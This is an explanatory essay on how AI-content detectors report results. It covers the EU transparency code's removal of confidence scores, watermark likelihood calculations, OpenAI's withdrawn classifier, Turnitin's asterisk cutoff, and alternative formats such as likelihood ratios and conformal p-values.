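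People who might depend on such an arrangement also want some open access. In early 2021 WITNESS and the Partnership on AI held focus groups of 12 to 15 journalists, activists, fact-checkers and community leaders from Brazil and sub-Saharan Africa. Many participants were inclined to accept controlled access through an intermediary, but WITNESS reports that they also asked for open options for the most vulnerable and poorly resourced groups, and warned against assuming that a country's dominant media houses are trusted or independent of the government. The groups were small, and the participants had already worked with WITNESS, so they don't represent the public. Their objection still points to a drawback of restricting access, because someone must decide who counts as a legitimate user.

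### How "confidence scores" left the EU Code

When anlen and Wojciak published their checklist in 2025, there were no settled guidelines on what a detector should tell its users. Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act has since addressed part of the question. It requires companies that provide generators to make their output machine-readably marked and detectable. A code of practice, drafted by independent experts, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. According to the European Commission, the final code came out on 10 June 2026 and the obligation took effect on 2 August, with a transition until 2 December for systems already on the market.

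The drafters changed their minds about scores between the European Commission's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* and the final version:

| | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | A free tool lets people verify content "with confidence scores" | Results give "an indication of the confidence" in their correctness, where feasible | No requirement |
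| Forensic detection | Required of companies whose models others can build on | Optional | Optional, and companies may limit the results to verified experts |
| Explanation | The evidence for the result, in terms people can understand | Whether the result rests on a watermark, metadata, forensic detection or another technique | The same, plus optional details such as how much of the content AI made |

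Measure 2.1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* requires companies that sign the code to offer a free way to check whether their own system made or altered a file, based on the marks they put there. The general public must be able to use the check if they may see the content. Measure 2.2 allows a company to add a forensic detector for its own content, in case someone has stripped the marks. Measure 2.3 requires results that ordinary people can easily understand. The three measures neither require nor prohibit a confidence score.

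The final text doesn't explain why the drafters removed the score. Measure 2.3 encourages companies to show detailed results only to some users, so that the public isn't overwhelmed by "possibly confusing information". This suggests that the drafters had come to share some of the concerns about displaying the score. The Code defines an effective tool as one whose results people can access and understand, but it sets no numerical test for this and makes user studies optional, so companies don't have to find out whether people understand the simpler results.

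The change on forensic detection has two explanations. The chairs who presented the European Commission's *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) said they had made elements of the first draft voluntary where these went beyond the AI Act. The final text adds that forensic detection was "not deemed mature enough" to meet the Act's requirements that a technique be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible.

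Companies may therefore restrict forensic results to verified experts with a legitimate need, including regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, researchers and civil-society organisations. The list doesn't include people whose own work a detector has flagged, who would have to find a journalist or civil-society group willing to run the check. The Code applies the same exception to watermark checks on plain text, which can also give misleading or low-confidence results, but any restriction on text checks must end once more reliable methods have become the state of the art.

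The Code also leaves out most of the products that prompted the dispute. Its detection measures apply to companies that provide generators and cover those companies' own output. Makers of marking and detection tools may sign the Code, but a business that sells only a forensic detector has no duty to.

### A watermark check and a forensic guess

The "confidence scores" in the first draft would have accompanied a check of whether a company's own generator made a file, which is narrower than checking whether any AI made it. The company adds a hidden pattern, called a watermark, to everything its generator produces. Its detector looks for that pattern, so the company can calculate how often the pattern would appear by chance.

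Suppose the pattern consists of 100 hidden bits, and the detector reads 100 bits from a file and counts how many match. In a file without the watermark, each bit has an even chance of matching, so about 50 will match. The chance that 80 or more match is about 1 in 1.8 billion. If 90% of watermarked files still reach 80 matches after ordinary handling, the likelihood ratio for a result of 80 or more is about 1.6 billion. Even if only one file in a million carried this watermark, the odds that a file with 80 or more matches was one of them would be about 1,600 to 1.

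A new generator from another company doesn't affect the confidence calculated for a watermark match, because its images match the watermark's pattern only by chance, as photographs do. A forensic detector has no known pattern to look for and relies on traces it learned from earlier fakes. A 99% confidence score shown with a watermark result can therefore be calculated directly, but with a forensic result it depends on past tests that may no longer apply.

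The watermark calculation covers accidental matches but not deliberate ones, and the Code lists copying a mark among the attacks that companies must consider. A mark may also show only that someone used an AI tool to edit a real photograph. Chance matches are more common in short texts because they have fewer places to hide a pattern, which is one reason to treat text watermarks with more caution than those in images. With 20 bits, the chance that at least 16 match, the same 80%, is about 1 in 170.

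A negative result is much weaker evidence. Suppose a stream contains 100 real images and 100 fakes, and 20 of the fakes come from the company whose watermark the tool can read. If the tool finds 18 of those 20, the remaining 182 images include 82 fakes, so an image with no detected watermark still has a 45% chance of being fake, compared with 50% before the check. The Code requires companies to state whether a result rests on a watermark, metadata or forensic detection, but a reader also needs to know that "not found" applies only to one company's marks.

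A company that adds a forensic detector for its own output avoids the main obstacle to recalibration, because it can make as many labelled fakes as it needs before it releases the generator. It can't do this for a rival's next generator, and the detector may mistake that generator's images for the company's own if they share enough traces.

### What OpenAI and Turnitin decided

OpenAI launched a free classifier for AI-written text on 31 January 2023 and withdrew it on 20 July, citing its "low rate of accuracy" in a notice added to *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). As the news site DIGIT reported, OpenAI stated in its launch post that the tool labelled 26% of AI-written texts and 9% of human texts "likely AI-written". OpenAI also warned that the tool was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, was sometimes extremely confident when wrong, and should not be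 the main basis for a decision.

Those rates give a flag a likelihood ratio of 2.9. At that ratio, 74% of flags would be right if half the texts in a batch were AI-written, but only 24% if a tenth were. The cautious word "likely" could not correct for this. Withdrawing the tool prevented further wrong flags, but it also removed whatever help the tool had given to people who understood its limits.

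Turnitin kept its percentage but hides low values. The percentage is the share of a document's qualifying text that the detector classifies as likely AI-generated, not a probability. For values from 1% to 19%, reports show an asterisk instead of the number and highlight no passages. Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the classic report view* says that results in this range are less reliable and more prone to false positives, and that Turnitin hides them to reduce misinterpretation. Reports made before 8 July 2024 may still show the number, according to Turnitin.

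Showing an asterisk in place of a low score is a form of abstention, and it addresses an error that the company found in its own tests, but it also creates an abrupt cutoff. If the detector flags 190 words of a 1,000-word essay, the teacher sees an asterisk and no highlighting, whereas 200 flagged words produce a score of "20%" with the passages highlighted. The teacher can still infer from the asterisk that the detector flagged something, because a document with nothing flagged shows 0%. A teacher who becomes suspicious can't examine the flagged passages, and the student can't defend them, because neither knows which they are.

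The cut-off doesn't help when an incorrect score is above 20%. A detector that mistakes a student's formal style for AI writing may flag most of an essay, and the report will then show a high percentage. Turnitin relies on the reader's judgement in such cases. Its *How should I review the AI Writing report?* states that the score is not meant to be definitive on its own and that the educator makes the decision.

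Many image and audio tools print a figure for every file, but its meaning varies between tools, as the audits also found. When WITNESS staff tested screenshots of AI avatars that had appeared in support of a military coup in West Africa, one result was "70% human" and another was an 8.5% probability of being AI-generated. The tools classified more than half of the screenshots as not made by AI.

### What other formats would fix

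None of the alternatives to a bare percentage restores calibration on an unseen generator, but each solves a different problem:

| Format | What it improves | What can go wrong with a new generator |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal bands | Remove precision that the score lacks | The phrase is wrong whenever the score is |
| Likelihood ratio | Keeps the base rate separate from the evidence | The ratio changes |
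| Error rates by generator | Show what the vendor has tested | The new generator isn't listed |
| Access for specialists only | Puts the result beside other evidence | The specialist sees the same wrong score |
| Warning or no result | Prevents numbers for files the tool can recognise as unsuitable | The tool may not recognise the file as unsuitable |
| Share of real items that score as high | Describes false alarms without using any fakes | Missed fakes remain invisible |

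A vendor might replace the number with verbal bands, such as "probably real" below 0.2, "uncertain" from 0.2 to 0.8 and "probably fake" above that. This hides the difference between 0.86 and 0.88 but exaggerates the difference between 0.79 and 0.81, which fall in different bands. The words also need calibration, since items labelled "probably real" should usually be real. In the two-band example, the new generator's fakes mostly scored around 0.1, so most would be labelled "probably real". An "uncertain" band helps only when unfamiliar fakes get middling scores.

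Likelihood ratios suit courts, where the judge or jury considers the other evidence. A member of the public could easily misread "this score is nine times as likely if the file is fake" as "this file is nine times as likely to be fake as real", which is true only when half the files are fake. The ratio also depends on the generator. In the example, a score of 0.9 had a ratio of 9 for the familiar generator and 1 for the new one. A vendor could print the range across all the generators it has tested, here 1 to 9, which would at least show that the strength of the evidence depends on the generator, which the user doesn't know. A later generator could still fall outside the range.

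If the vendor published error rates for both generators in the example, a reader could work out that a "real" verdict leaves a 10% or a 50% chance of a fake, depending on the generator. A forger could use the same rates to choose the generator that the detector misses most often. anlen and Wojciak recommend that vendors publish general information about what a detector covers, without details that would help someone evade it. The date of the last update and a list of tested generators would be less useful than error rates to both forgers and readers.

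Experts can notice when a score conflicts with everything else they know. Before Ghana's last general election, the experts working with WITNESS recognised that their own detector had wrongly flagged a recording of the president. In Mexico, public tools gave conflicting results on two versions of a picture that appeared to show President López Obrador with the drug trafficker El Chapo, which anlen calls "worse than no answer at all". Specialists with better tools identified the manipulated version. Their advantage came partly from those tools and partly from their training, so the public tools' scores would not have been enough for them.

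A tool can warn reliably only about properties it can detect in the file, such as low resolution, radio-quality sound or an unsupported language. Some tools could not analyse a leaked recording in Cambodia because they did not support Khmer, but their users at least knew they had no result. A tool often can't detect from the file that the generator is new, so it won't show a warning.

A vendor could report the share of real items that score as high as the item being checked. This share is the p-value from conformal prediction, and it doesn't depend on the generator. The vendor could say that "about 1 in 100 genuine photographs score this high." For someone accused of faking a genuine picture, this gives the error rate that matters most, provided that the vendor calculated it from similar photographs.

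An accused person would also need a record of the test. The EU Code already requires companies to provide, on request, a digitally signed copy of a result that identifies the file, the tool and the time of the check. If a forensic vendor added the score, the threshold, the product version and the false positive rate on similar genuine files, another expert could repeat the test and challenge the result. The vendor could give this record to the people affected by a decision without showing a percentage to every visitor to its website.
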